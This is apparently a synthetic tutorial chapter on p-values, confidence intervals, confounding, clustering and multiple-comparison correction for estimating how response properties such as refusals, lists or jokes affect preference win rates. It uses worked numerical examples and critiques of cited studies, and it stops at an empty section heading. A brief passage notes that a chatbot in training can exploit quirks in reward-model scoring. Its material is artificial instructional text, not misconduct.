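# Statistical significance and multiple-comparison correction for concept effects on preference win rates

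## Preference comparisons, concepts and what a p-value says

A preference comparison is a judgement in which someone reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Companies that build chatbots collect these judgements in large numbers, from paid annotators, from users and from other AI models, and they train new models on the results. The record of a comparison usually holds a choice and no reason for it. Researchers therefore look for properties of the responses that go along with winning, such as refusing the request, using a bulleted list or making a joke. A significance test helps them judge whether a property's apparent advantage is more than luck would readily produce. Multiple-comparison correction adjusts the test when they try many properties at once. (In that phrase "comparison" is the statisticians' word for a test. Everywhere else here it means one judgement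 between two responses.)

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical pair from Community Alignment, a dataset of human choices between chatbot responses. A user asks for fashion inspiration for a formal event. One response recommends a classic black tuxedo with a white shirt and a bow tie. The other prioritizes sustainability and suggests renting an outfit or buying one second-hand. The annotator preferred the first response.

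The annotator is the judge in this comparison. A judge can also be a language model told to pick the better response, or a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score. A concept is a describable property that one response can show more than the other, here "emphasizes sustainability". The concept's win rate is the share of comparisons won by the response that shows it more. A win rate of 50% means the concept has no association with the judge's choice.

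The count excludes pairs in which both responses push sustainability or neither does, because the judge's choice there carries no information about the concept. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) also exclude such ties when they compute win rates for 29 features in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) counted preferences in 2,500 human comparisons from a dataset that developers use to train reward models. When only one response had list-style structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Whether 54.4% is far enough from 50% to be evidence of a preference depends on how many comparisons it is based on.

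The p-value depends on the number of comparisons because single choices are noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons.

### Who studies win rates

People who train on preference data have the most direct interest in knowing which effects are real, because a model trained to win comparisons will learn whatever features win them. On LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbot responses, Movva and colleagues found that refusing the request lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. (This change is the Δ win-rate, which the next section explains.) Many of the refusals were correct because the requests were toxic, but the users had voted for the toxic alternative. The researchers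 then reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons where this pattern was strongest, which would have corrupted good labels if the refusal effect had been a fluke. When they trained a small reward model on the result, its accuracy on the safety part of a standard benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where random guessing gives 25%, and its other scores held steady.

The same question applies to reward models, which developers train on pairs to score the preferred response above the rejected one. They then train a chatbot to earn high scores. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the score, a single number, does not show which behaviours produced it. A chatbot in training can exploit any quirk in the scoring. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that all five reward models it tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly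 than when it came with an admission of doubt.

Auditors of AI judges have another reason to examine preference data, which is that they often do not know in advance which biases to suspect. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) compared the choices of three language models with those of human annotators on 27,734 pairs of responses, using software that proposed 32 candidate concepts. All three models tended to prefer responses about concrete structures and measurable processes, while the humans tended to prefer flexibility and uncertainty.

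A win rate is specific to a judge and a set of comparisons. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that, among fifteen AI judges, cheap models had a strong bias towards long-winded responses and the most capable ones had none. In the data of Movva and colleagues, jokes make a response more likely to win on Reddit but less likely to win in two datasets of annotators' choices.

### One test worked through

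Suppose a researcher has 400 comparisons in which exactly one of the two responses contains a joke, and the joking response wins 224 of them. The win rate is 56%. (The numbers are invented for the example.)

The test starts from the null hypothesis that the concept has no association with the judge's choice. If this is true, the joking response wins each comparison with probability one half. A researcher can compare this prediction with the data without believing the null hypothesis.

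The prediction is 200 wins out of 400, give or take some luck. The standard error measures how much luck: it is the typical distance between the observed win rate and the true one. For a true win rate of 50% and 400 independent comparisons it is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points, which is 10 wins. The observed win rate lies 6 points above the prediction, so in units of the standard error the distance is

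z = (0.56 − 0.50) / 0.025 = 2.4.

With 400 coin tosses the possible win rates follow a bell curve very closely, and a bell curve has about 0.8% of its area more than 2.4 standard errors above the centre. The researcher did not know beforehand whether jokes would help or hurt, so an equally large shortfall, 176 wins or fewer, would have been just as striking. Adding the two tails gives p ≈ 0.016. (Exact coin-toss probabilities in place of the bell curve give about 0.019, a difference that matters little here.)

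That number is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. This definition follows *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, which Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) published for the American Statistical Association (ASA). One of the other assumptions here is that the 400 comparisons are independent, which fails if, say, a single annotator who likes jokes supplied half of them.

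Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is at or below a threshold, conventionally 0.05. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the threshold is part of the study's design and must be set before anyone sees the data. With 400 comparisons and a threshold of 0.05, a result is significant if there are at least 220 wins or at most 180, so the result for jokes is significant.

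A confidence interval gives more information than a verdict of significant or not significant. It is the range of true win rates that the same kind of test would not reject. For 224 wins out of 400, the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 61%, so the data are consistent with jokes being a substantial advantage and also with jokes hardly mattering. If researchers computed such intervals in many studies, and the assumptions held each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

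The rule can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a significant result for a concept that has no association with the choice. With a threshold of 0.05, this happens about 5% of the time when the null hypothesis is true. A false negative is a failure to detect an association that exists, and its probability depends on the size of the association. If the true win rate of jokes is 56%, a study of 400 comparisons will reach the 220 wins needed for significance about 67% of the time. This is the test's power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. The remaining 33% are false negatives. For a true win rate of 53%, the power is only about 23%.

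### Misreadings of the p-value

The calculation behind p = 0.016 assumes that chance alone was operating, so the p-value cannot also be the probability of that assumption. Wasserstein and Lazar explicitly reject reading it as "there is a 1.6% probability that this is just chance", and Greenland and colleagues call that reading "completely backwards".

An example shows how much the two quantities can differ. Suppose we test 1,000 concepts, each with its own 400 comparisons, and 900 have no association with the choice while 100 have a true win rate of 56%. At the 0.05 threshold, about 45 of the 900 and 67 of the 100 will be significant, so 45 of the 112 significant results, or 40%, are false positives. If 500 of the concepts have the association and 500 do not, the same test yields about 335 true positives and 25 false ones, and the share of false positives falls to 7%. The probability that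 a significant result is a false positive depends on how many of the tested concepts are associated with the choice, and the p-value contains no information about that.

The p-value is not a measure of the effect's size either, since it mixes the size with the number of comparisons:

| Wins / comparisons | Win rate | z | p-value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 / 100 | 56% | 1.2 | 0.23 | 46% to 66% |
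| 62 / 100 | 62% | 2.4 | 0.016 | 52% to 72% |
| 224 / 400 | 56% | 2.4 | 0.016 | 51% to 61% |
| 20,240 / 40,000 | 50.6% | 2.4 | 0.016 | 50.1% to 51.1% |

The last three rows share a p-value. In one of them the concept may raise a response's win rate a great deal, while in another it raises it by about half a percentage point, which few developers would act on. Preference datasets are often large enough to make the bottom row realistic. The first row has the same win rate as the joke example but is far from significant, only because it has fewer comparisons.

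That first row also shows why a large p-value is not evidence that a concept makes no difference, since an interval from 46% to 66% is compatible with a large effect. *UNMASK* (2026) reports an example of this uncertainty. It describes an automatic search for features that predict the preferred response in a benchmark for reward models. In one subset of the benchmark, none of 95 candidate features was significant, which could mean either that the subset has no surface pattern or that it has one the candidates could not express.

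A significant result also doesn't guarantee that the next study will find one. Suppose the true win rate of jokes is 56% and two teams each collect 400 new comparisons. Each team has a 67% chance of a significant result, so even if neither makes a mistake, the chance that one finds significance and the other does not is 2 × 0.67 × 0.33, or about 44%.

Joking responses may also be shorter or less formal than their rivals, or come from a better model, so p = 0.016 does not prove that the jokes caused the wins. Movva and colleagues control for length and still describe their concepts only as correlates of the annotators' choices. They found that responses stressing sustainability, like the one about the formal outfit, did very badly in Community Alignment. Three quarters of those annotators placed themselves at the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely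 explanation. After reading the examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the users had asked.

Statisticians still disagree about how much weight the 0.05 threshold deserves. The American Statistical Association's (ASA) 2016 statement warned against basing conclusions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold, and called a p-value near 0.05, taken by itself, weak evidence against the null hypothesis. A 2019 editorial in one of the association's journals went further and recommended dropping "p < 0.05" and "statistically significant" altogether. That year the association's president convened a task force, which produced the *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability*. *Thoughts on "The American Statistical Association President's Task Force Statement"* (2021) reproduces a passage in which Megan Higgs quotes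 the task force's position that p-values, "properly applied and interpreted", should not be abandoned. Studies of preference data still use the threshold, so their readers need to know what conclusions it can support.

### The best of thirty

So far we have assumed that the researcher chose to test jokes before looking at the data. Current studies rarely work like that. Movva and colleagues tested between 16 and 31 concepts on each of the datasets whose full results they list. Suppose the researcher tested thirty concepts and reported jokes because they had the smallest p-value. If none of the thirty was associated with the choice, and the tests were independent, the smallest p-value would still be 0.016 or lower about 39% of the time.

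The 224 wins and the calculation are the same, but luck now produces such a result in roughly four searches out of ten, compared with about one in sixty tests of a concept chosen in advance. Greenland and colleagues write that every p-value rests on the assumption, among others, that nobody selected it for presentation because it was small. Wasserstein and Lazar write that a reader cannot interpret a reported p-value without knowing how many analyses the researchers ran and how they chose which to report.

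## How a concept's effect on the win rate is estimated

The joke example relied on the assumptions that someone had already recorded which response contained the joke, and that the joking responses did not differ in any other way that mattered from the responses they were compared with. Preference datasets rarely come with such labels, and responses that differ in one respect usually differ in others too. Movva and colleagues handle the labelling with software that proposes concepts, and use a regression to control for one of the other differences, length. Wedgwood and colleagues adopted most of this method for their study of AI judges.

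### From pairs of texts to concepts

The method first uses a language model to convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then subtracts response B's list from response A's to represent how the two responses differ. This difference is hard to interpret because none of the 1,536 numbers corresponds to anything a reader would recognise.

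The researchers then train a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) on these differences for each dataset. This small neural network learns to reconstruct each difference from 32 features, of which about four are nonzero for an average pair. Because so few features are used per pair, each one tends to represent a single recurring kind of difference. Larger SAEs produced more redundant features and predicted the choices hardly any better.

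A feature's value, z, is positive if response A shows the concept more, negative if response B does, and zero if the feature isn't used to describe the pair. Many SAEs don't allow negative values, and the researchers found that these SAEs tend to learn each concept twice, once for response A and once for response B.

Next, a language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and writes a short description of how the two responses differ, such as "refuses user's request". The researchers discard descriptions that fit other pairs too poorly, a check discussed in a later section. None of the steps so far use the judges' choices.

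### The Δ win-rate

To measure a concept's effect, the researchers set aside the pairs with z = 0 and give each remaining pair a marker D, which is 1 if response A shows the concept more and 0 if response B does. They then fit a logistic regression:

Pr(A wins) = σ(α + βD + γx)

Here x is the difference in word count between the responses, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. A computer finds the α, β and γ that make the observed choices most probable. The Δ win-rate is then

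Δ = the average over these comparisons of [σ(α + β + γx) − σ(α + γx)].

The term in brackets is A's predicted chance of winning if A shows the concept minus its predicted chance if B shows it, with the length difference unchanged. Statisticians call the average of this term an average marginal effect.

The simplest case has a random response order and a judge who cares neither about length nor about which response comes first. If the concept's win rate is w, response A wins with probability w when it has the concept. When B has it, A wins only if the concept loses, which has probability 1 − w. So

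Δ = w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1,

and a 56% win rate is a Δ of 12 points. If the 400 joking responses from the earlier example are split evenly between the two positions, the regression gives β = 0.48 with a standard error of 0.20. Dividing one by the other gives z = 2.4, as the coin-toss calculation did (this z is the test statistic, not the feature's value). The null hypothesis that w is 50% has become the null hypothesis that β is zero.

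Δ is twice the difference between the win rate and 50%. On LMArena, refusing has a Δ of −31 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 34.5%. Subtracting the full 31 points from 50% would wrongly give 19%. Markdown formatting such as headings and lists has a Δ of +19 there, or a win rate of about 59.5%. The 65.5% win rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues found for list-style structure would be a Δ of +31 points, before any adjustment for length.

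### Two regressions with one symbol

Movva and colleagues also rank concepts by a coefficient, and it comes from a different regression, although they write it with the same letter. This graded regression uses the feature's value itself in place of D:

Pr(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γx)

Here β reflects how strongly a pair shows the concept as well as which response shows it. Pairs with z = 0 stay in the analysis. The researchers also rescale z to a standard deviation of 1, so a rare concept can have a small β even if its effect is large in the pairs where it occurs.

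In the Community Alignment dataset, two concepts have almost the same average coefficient but different Δ win-rates, mostly because one is active in fewer pairs. Unstructured prose without an outline or template is active in 10% of pairs, with an average coefficient of −0.25 and a Δ win-rate of −35 points. Cultural or spiritual reflection in place of practical details is active in 27% of pairs, with an average coefficient of −0.26 and a Δ win-rate of −25 points. Both coefficients come from a version of the graded regression that lets β vary between annotators. If a concept is either absent or present at one fixed strength, a coefficient b and a prevalence p imply a Δ win-rate of about 2σ(b/√p) − 1. For these two concepts, the formula gives −38 and −25 points, close to the published figures.

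A concept's effect can also be significant in one regression but not the other. Movva and colleagues list each concept's Δ beside a mark showing whether the concept has a significant relationship with preference, but they don't specify which regression the mark comes from. The graded one seems more likely, because they call its β the coefficient of interest. If so, the mark doesn't test the Δ beside it, and a concept could have a large Δ without a mark, or a mark with a Δ near zero.

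### Holding length constant

The term γx is there because many judges favour longer responses, and many concepts make a response longer. Suppose exactly one response contains a list in each of 1,000 comparisons, and the judge considers only length, picking the longer response 60% of the time. The response with the list is longer in 800 comparisons and wins 480 of them. It is shorter in the other 200 and wins 80. Responses with a list therefore have a win rate of 56%, with a p-value of about 0.00015, even though the judge ignores lists.

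The apparent effect of lists disappears when length is held fixed. Longer responses with a list win 60% of the time, and so do longer responses without one, so a regression that includes length gives Δ = 0. The regression can separate the two effects only because the list is in the shorter response in 200 comparisons. With almost no such comparisons, it could not distinguish a preference for lists from a preference for length. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had this problem. Its researchers constructed pairs to differ in quality, but the better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the human comparisons. They had annotators judge pairs again after inverting the lengths, and still concluded that their analysis could not separate length bias from quality.

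Length can be held constant in two ways. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which corrects a chatbot leaderboard for an AI judge's preference for long answers, estimates what the judge would prefer if both responses had the same length. The Δ win-rate averages the concept's effect over the length differences that actually occurred. The two estimates differ because a concept changes the win probability less when length already makes one response very likely to win. With β = 0.48, the concept changes the win probability by 12 percentage points between responses of equal length, but by only 5 points where length alone would give A an 88% chance of winning.

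Researchers may not always want to control for length. If annotators like worked examples partly because they make an answer fuller, some of the examples' advantage comes from length, and the regression removes it. Researchers should control for length when they want to know whether examples help beyond the words they add, but a developer who wants to know what users will reward should probably not.

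### Which model wrote the response

Length is easy to measure, but the model that wrote a response is a worse confounder because it affects everything in the response. Suppose one model beats another 80% of the time because its answers are more accurate, and it also puts an emoji in every answer while the other never does. Responses with emojis then win 80% of the time even if no judge notices the emojis, and controlling for length may not change that.

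In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), users submit a dataset and a question, two AI models each produce a full analysis, and the user votes for one without knowing which model wrote which. The paper covers 2,038 votes from 779 users on 12 models, and measures nine features of each analysis, such as its running time and number of tables. Claude Opus 5 won 88.5% of its comparisons and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 14.5%, so any feature typical of Claude Opus 5's analyses would appear to win votes, even if it had no effect on them.

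Their regression for a single feature is

Pr(A wins) = σ(δ + η_a − η_b + αz),

where η_a and η_b are the strengths of the two competing models, δ captures any preference for position A, and z is now the standardised difference between the two analyses on that feature (on a logarithmic scale). Without the feature and the position term, this is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning match results into ratings. The strengths account for the wins that a model's overall quality would predict. What remains for the feature to explain is whether a model does better than usual against a given opponent when its analysis has, say, more tables than usual.

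Sun and colleagues report the result as an odds ratio, e^α. Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and an odds ratio of 1 means no association. With a ratio of 1.59, an analysis that would otherwise have a 50% chance of winning has a 61% chance if it is one standard deviation higher than the other on that feature. The table gives their results, with 95% intervals in brackets. The "joint" column comes from a single regression that includes all nine features.

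| Feature | Raw win rate | Odds ratio, separate | Odds ratio, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer duration | 69.3% | 1.83 (1.56–2.17) | 1.59 (1.29–1.99) |
| More tables | 68.7% | 1.68 (1.46–1.96) | 1.58 (1.34–1.91) |
| More words | 68.3% | 1.28 (1.11–1.52) | 0.81 (0.52–1.26) |
| More files | 67.2% | 1.48 (1.25–1.82) | 1.24 (1.01–1.57) |
| More tool calls | 64.1% | 1.48 (1.29–1.72) | 1.08 (0.74–1.55) |
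| More model turns | 62.4% | 1.51 (1.31–1.75) | 0.99 (0.67–1.48) |
| More figures | 57.2% | 1.51 (1.29–1.83) | 1.68 (1.36–2.14) |
| More pages | 50.4% | 1.31 (1.14–1.55) | 0.73 (0.45–1.14) |
| More tokens | 49.7% | 1.56 (1.32–1.87) | 0.94 (0.66–1.32) |

The analysis that used more tokens (the units of text that a model processes and produces) won 49.7% of the time, which looks like no association. Once the regression accounts for the models, using more tokens is associated with winning. This is most likely because some weak models use a lot of tokens, which hides the advantage in the raw win rate. Word count shows the opposite pattern, with the third-highest raw win rate but the smallest separate odds ratio, probably because stronger models also write more.

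The adjustment gives each model one strength for all tasks, so it does not account for a model being better on some datasets than others. A model that is especially good with one dataset may run longer on it and also win because its output is better, but the regression would attribute the win to the running time.

Comparing two responses from the same model avoids differences between models. A single model wrote all the candidate responses in Community Alignment, so differences between models cannot explain its penalty for sustainability. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares responses from different models and from the same model in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated responses from 21 models on a scale of 1 to 100. Among first responses to the same prompt, the model and display position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings, and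 adding twelve features of the text raised this only to 25.6%. With model and position held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.6 more rating points, and the same increase in refusal language went with 2.1 fewer. In later turns, where people rated two responses from the same model, the effects were in the same direction but smaller, at 1.8 more points for length and 0.8 fewer for refusal language.

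The Δ win-rates of Movva and colleagues control for length but not for the model, so the +19 points for Markdown on LMArena may partly reflect differences between models that use it a lot and models that don't. Arena, the organisation behind LMArena, includes length and formatting alongside the models in one Bradley–Terry regression. *MedArena* (2026) does the same for clinicians' votes and adds citations. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds tone and emojis, and reports a coefficient of 0.238 for answer length but only 0.029 for Markdown headers. It cautions that the analysis is still observational, since a positive tone may go along with better answers.

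### Separate and joint tests

Researchers can give each concept its own regression, as Movva and colleagues do for their Δ win-rates, or put all the concepts into one. The two approaches test different null hypotheses. A separate regression tests whether a concept is associated with winning among pairs that match on the controls, such as length, while a joint regression tests whether it is associated with winning among pairs that also match on all the other concepts.

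In DSArena, all nine features are significant in the separate regressions, but only duration, tables, figures and files are significant in the joint one. Longer runs tend to involve more tool calls, more turns and more text, so the separate estimate for each of these features also includes effects of the others. Sun and colleagues conclude that turns and word count seem to matter mostly because they occur alongside other features that users reward, such as figures and tables.

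That may be right, but the joint estimates are also much less precise. For word count, the interval runs from 1.11 to 1.52 in the separate regression and from 0.52 to 1.26 in the joint one, which is nearly three times as wide on a logarithmic scale. The cause is the same as in *JudgmentBench*. If reports with more words nearly always have more pages too, few comparisons can separate the two effects. The joint interval includes effects from roughly halving the odds to raising them by a quarter, so it does not establish that word count is irrelevant.

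A concept can also gain significance in a joint test. Suppose worked examples help a response, disclaimers hurt it, and cautious models tend to supply both. In 900 of 1,000 comparisons, one response has both and the other has neither. The two effects cancel, so each side wins half. In the remaining 100, one response has the examples and the other has the disclaimers, and the one with the examples wins 70 times. The response with examples therefore wins 520 of the 1,000 comparisons, or 52%, with a p-value of 0.21. A joint regression separates the two effects. It predicts a win rate of 60% for responses with examples when the two responses do not differ in disclaimers, with a p-value of about 0.0002, and 40% for responses with disclaimers when the two do not differ in examples.

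Movva and colleagues found that responses that avoid sexual content have a Δ of −14 points on LMArena. Many such responses are presumably refusals, which the same users strongly dislike, so refusal might have explained the penalty. To test this, the researchers added the refusal feature to the regression, and the penalty persisted. They also removed every pair in which either response explicitly refused, 8.8% of the dataset, and the effect did not change. This rules out refusal as the whole explanation. Neither check held constant other features that may accompany sexual content, such as a more vivid style, so those could still contribute to the effect.

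The choice of concepts for a joint regression affects the results. When Movva and colleagues added ten concepts from a rival method to their own ten on each of five datasets, the number of their concepts that were significant fell from 43 of 50 to 34. A study's description also may not match what it held constant. Wedgwood and colleagues describe their Δ win-rate as computed "while holding other features constant", but the formula in their appendix controls only for length, so they test each concept separately.

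The choice of test depends on its purpose. Separate tests are useful for examining what a reward model might learn from a dataset because, as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature that merely accompanies the cause of the judges' choice. Determining which of several overlapping properties the judges respond to requires a joint test and enough comparisons in which those properties do not always vary together.

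### Absent concepts, ties and response order

The Δ win-rate leaves out pairs with z = 0, so it describes only the comparisons in which the concept distinguishes the responses. On LMArena, these are 16% of pairs for refusals and 45% for Markdown formatting. A concept with a larger Δ therefore doesn't necessarily affect more choices. The SAE also sets a feature to zero when its value is small, so pairs with z = 0 can still differ slightly in the concept. To compare the same concepts across datasets, Movva and colleagues instead had a language model label 10,000 pairs per dataset, using +1 or −1 to mark which response showed the concept more and 0 if it applied to neither.

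In some datasets, the judge can declare a tie. Movva and colleagues use tied pairs to train the SAE but drop them from the regressions, so their Δ applies only to comparisons with a winner. If the joke data had contained 200 ties besides the 224 wins and 176 losses, jokes would have won 37% of all comparisons and lost 29%, a gap of 8 points, but Δ would still have been 12. In PRISM, where people rated up to four responses at a time, the researchers kept only the pair with the best and worst responses and treated the other pairs as ties. This probably makes the effects look larger than they would for two randomly chosen responses.

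Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. In Wedgwood and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response 61.2% of the time, GPT-5.1 53.1% and Gemini 3 Flash 52.1%, although the order was random. If a concept had no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices, but responses with that concept came second in 70% of comparisons by chance, its raw win rate would be 0.7 × 61.2% + 0.3 × 38.8%, or about 54.5%.

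The sign-split regression avoids this error. Response A wins 38.8% of the time whichever response has the concept, so α accounts for the judge's position bias and Δ is zero. Random ordering also protects the raw win rate from this error, and if exactly half of the responses with the concept appear in each position, Δ = 2w − 1 holds even for a biased judge. A strong position bias still makes real effects look smaller, because the judge decides fewer comparisons on the responses' content.

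## How many independent observations the data contain

The joke example assumed that its 400 comparisons were independent, meaning that the result of one does not help predict another. Ordinary regression software makes the same assumption. Preference datasets often violate it, because one annotator judges dozens of pairs and several comparisons come from the same conversation. An annotator who picks the best of four responses can produce three rows, one for each rejected response. If the winner contains a joke and the losers don't, jokes get three wins from one decision. Movva and colleagues write their model for independent comparisons "for simplicity", but apply it to data that include multi-turn conversations and prompts with more than two candidate responses.

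Dependence between rows usually makes the standard error of a win rate too small without changing the estimate itself. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that this error is hard to catch by inspection because the only visible effect is a narrower interval. The study treats a prompt, its paraphrases and every response to them as one cluster of related rows. In one of its measurements, counting rows instead of clusters would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

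### The design effect

Suppose 20 annotators supplied the 400 joke comparisons, 20 each. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to repeated model outputs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of rows per cluster, and ρ is the correlation between two outcomes from the same cluster, where the outcome is whether the joking response won. A ρ of 0.1 means that the annotators' individual win rates for jokes have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, which seems plausible for a matter of taste.

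The design effect is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 400 rows carry as much information as 400 / 2.9 ≈ 138 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.9, from 2.5 to 4.3 points. The 56% win rate is only 1.4 standard errors above 50%, and the p-value rises from 0.016 to 0.16.

Collecting more judgements from the same people adds very little information. If each of the 20 annotators judged 100 pairs, the 2,000 judgements would be equivalent to about 183 independent ones, and that number could never exceed 20 / 0.1 = 200 however many more pairs they judged. Four hundred annotators who judged one pair each would provide 400 independent judgements.

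A dataset has no single effective sample size, because the correlation can also differ between concepts within it. For example, annotators may disagree about jokes but agree about refusals.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared the two kinds of standard error on real test results. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 3.05 times as large once the calculation allowed for shared passages. That ratio would imply a ρ of about 0.54 if every passage had the same number of questions. On RACE-H, a reading test with 3,498 questions in 1,045 clusters, the ratio was only 1.10, which would imply a ρ of about 0.09 under the same assumption.

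### Twenty thousand judgements of two hundred pairs

Researchers can query an AI judge about the same pair as often as they like, so a dataset can have far more rows than independent observations. Blumer and colleagues studied how language models choose when neither option is better. They used 200 numbers below 1,000, 200 common American first names and 199 invented city names. In each domain, they arranged the items in a random circle and paired neighbours, so each item appeared in two of the roughly 200 pairs. They asked each model about every pair in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question, such as "Which of the two names do you personally fancy?" This produced about 20,000 judgements per model and domain.

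Treating the judgements as independent would give a standard error of √(0.25 / 20,000) = 0.0035. But if a model always gives the same answer about a pair, the data contain only 200 separate results, and the standard error is √(0.25 / 200) = 0.035, ten times as large. (In the formula, m = 100 and ρ = 1 give a design effect of 100.) Real models are less consistent, but even a ρ of 0.1 would give a design effect of 10.9, and the naive standard error would be less than a third of the correct one.

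The researchers avoided this error by averaging the judgements on each pair into a single win rate. They then used a t-test, which compares how far the average of these win rates is from 0.5 with how much they vary from pair to pair. To allow for 183 tests, they applied a Bonferroni correction, which in effect lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/183, or about 0.00027.

Many of the 29 features passed the significance test. All five models preferred larger numbers, which won 70% to 79% of the time, and names that were more common among babies born in 2020, which won 65% to 75% of the time. The "bouba" letters in the paper's title, which sound soft while "kiki" letters sound sharp, significantly raised names' win rates in three of the five models.

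GPT-5 Mini chose the first-presented number 48% of the time, and testing the pair averages also explains why this small departure from 50% is highly significant. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a model that consistently prefers one of the two numbers picks the first-presented one exactly half the time. The pair averages for this feature therefore lie close to 50% with very little spread, which makes a small shift detectable.

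The effects of overlapping features remain mixed together even when the observations are counted correctly. In the main data, multiples of 10 won 37% to 52% of the time. But when the researchers built pairs that differed in this feature and kept the others as constant as possible, multiples of 10 won 81% to 85% of the time.

### What a random ranking looks like

Blumer and colleagues added three columns to their tables as a check. For each column, they shuffled the items into a random ranking and let the higher-ranked item win every time, so any link between a feature and winning was due to chance. The win rates in these columns still range from 32% to 61%, and ten of them are marked as significant. In one random ranking, names with more bouba letters won 58% of the time.

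According to the table captions, the stars are Bonferroni-corrected, but that can't be right for these columns. With 200 all-or-nothing pairs, a win rate of 58% is about 2.3 standard errors above 50%, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.02. A win rate would have to be about 63% to pass the corrected threshold. The appendix describes a simulation that uses 25,000 random rankings to produce a range of chance win rates for each feature, but it does not explain the stars.

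The most likely explanation is that the researchers corrected only the p-values of real models. They count 183 tests, which is exactly the number of cells for real models (12 number features and 15 name features for five models each, and 12 city features for four), and all ten stars fit uncorrected p-values. The table comparing temperature settings seems to have the same problem, because it repeats win rates from the main table with more stars. The text also describes Claude Haiku 4.5 as significantly avoiding multiples of 10, multiples of 5 and even numbers, but those effects have stars in the temperature table and not in the main one.

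The random columns show how often chance produces stars when results are uncorrected. They contain 108 win rates that could vary, so a 5% false positive rate would produce about five stars, but there are ten. Some of the excess may be luck, but each item also appears in two pairs, so the comparisons are not independent. In a random ranking, an item that beats one neighbour has a two-in-three chance of beating the other. This makes the true standard error about 11% to 15% larger than the t-test assumes, depending on the feature, and raises the false positive rate to 8% or 9%, which would produce between eight and ten stars on average.

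Blumer and colleagues call their p-values conservative because each pair counts only once. The calculation suggests the p-values are slightly too small, since a name a model likes tends to win both its pairs. This error matters more at strict thresholds. At a threshold of 0.00027, it would multiply the false positive rate by about four to six, but effects as large as the preference for bigger numbers would still be clearly significant.

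Treating each judgement as an independent observation would have been far worse, because a judge with a fixed random ranking gives the same answer to all 100 queries about a pair. The 58% for bouba letters would then have appeared to be about 23 standard errors from 50%.

### When the level of analysis changes the verdict

A coarser unit does not always give a larger p-value. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides a counterexample. It compares the accuracy of AI judges that score texts against lists of criteria, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Jev, a model that returns probabilities and writes no text. On a set of 25 dialogues with up to ten criteria each, both of these judges gave verdicts on 228 dialogue-criterion pairs. Gemini alone was right on 30 pairs and Jev alone on 12, a lead of 7.9 percentage points for Gemini.

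A test that treated the 228 verdicts as independent gave a p-value of 0.008, which rose to 0.19 after a correction for 27 comparisons. When the researchers instead resampled whole dialogues (a later section explains the method), the lead remained significant after the same correction.

Resampling dialogues gives an interval of 2.7 to 13.5 points for Gemini's lead, which implies a standard error of about 2.8 points, and treating the verdicts as independent gives about the same. A difficult dialogue probably hurts both judges, so much of its effect cancels in the difference between them. The two analyses disagree about significance because the correction multiplies the p-value by 24, which magnifies small differences in how the methods estimate very small probabilities. Twenty-five dialogues are too few to settle those differences. A simpler count by dialogue, with Gemini ahead in 10, Jev in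 2 and 13 tied, gives a p-value of 0.039 before any correction. Gemini's lead is probably real, but its significance after correction depends too much on the method to be reliable.

Rao and Callison-Burch also tried larger units in datasets where several texts answered the same prompt. This widened nine of twelve intervals. GPT-5.6 Luna's lead over Jev on one dataset had an interval of 0.3 to 7.7 points with 60 replies as the units. With the 12 conversations that prompted those replies as the units, the interval was −0.3 to 8.7 points, and the lead was no longer significant. In another dataset, a lead for Jev became significant when they used 30 questions as the units instead of 120 answers. They describe intervals from so few groups as rough.

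### Averaging, robust errors and mixed models

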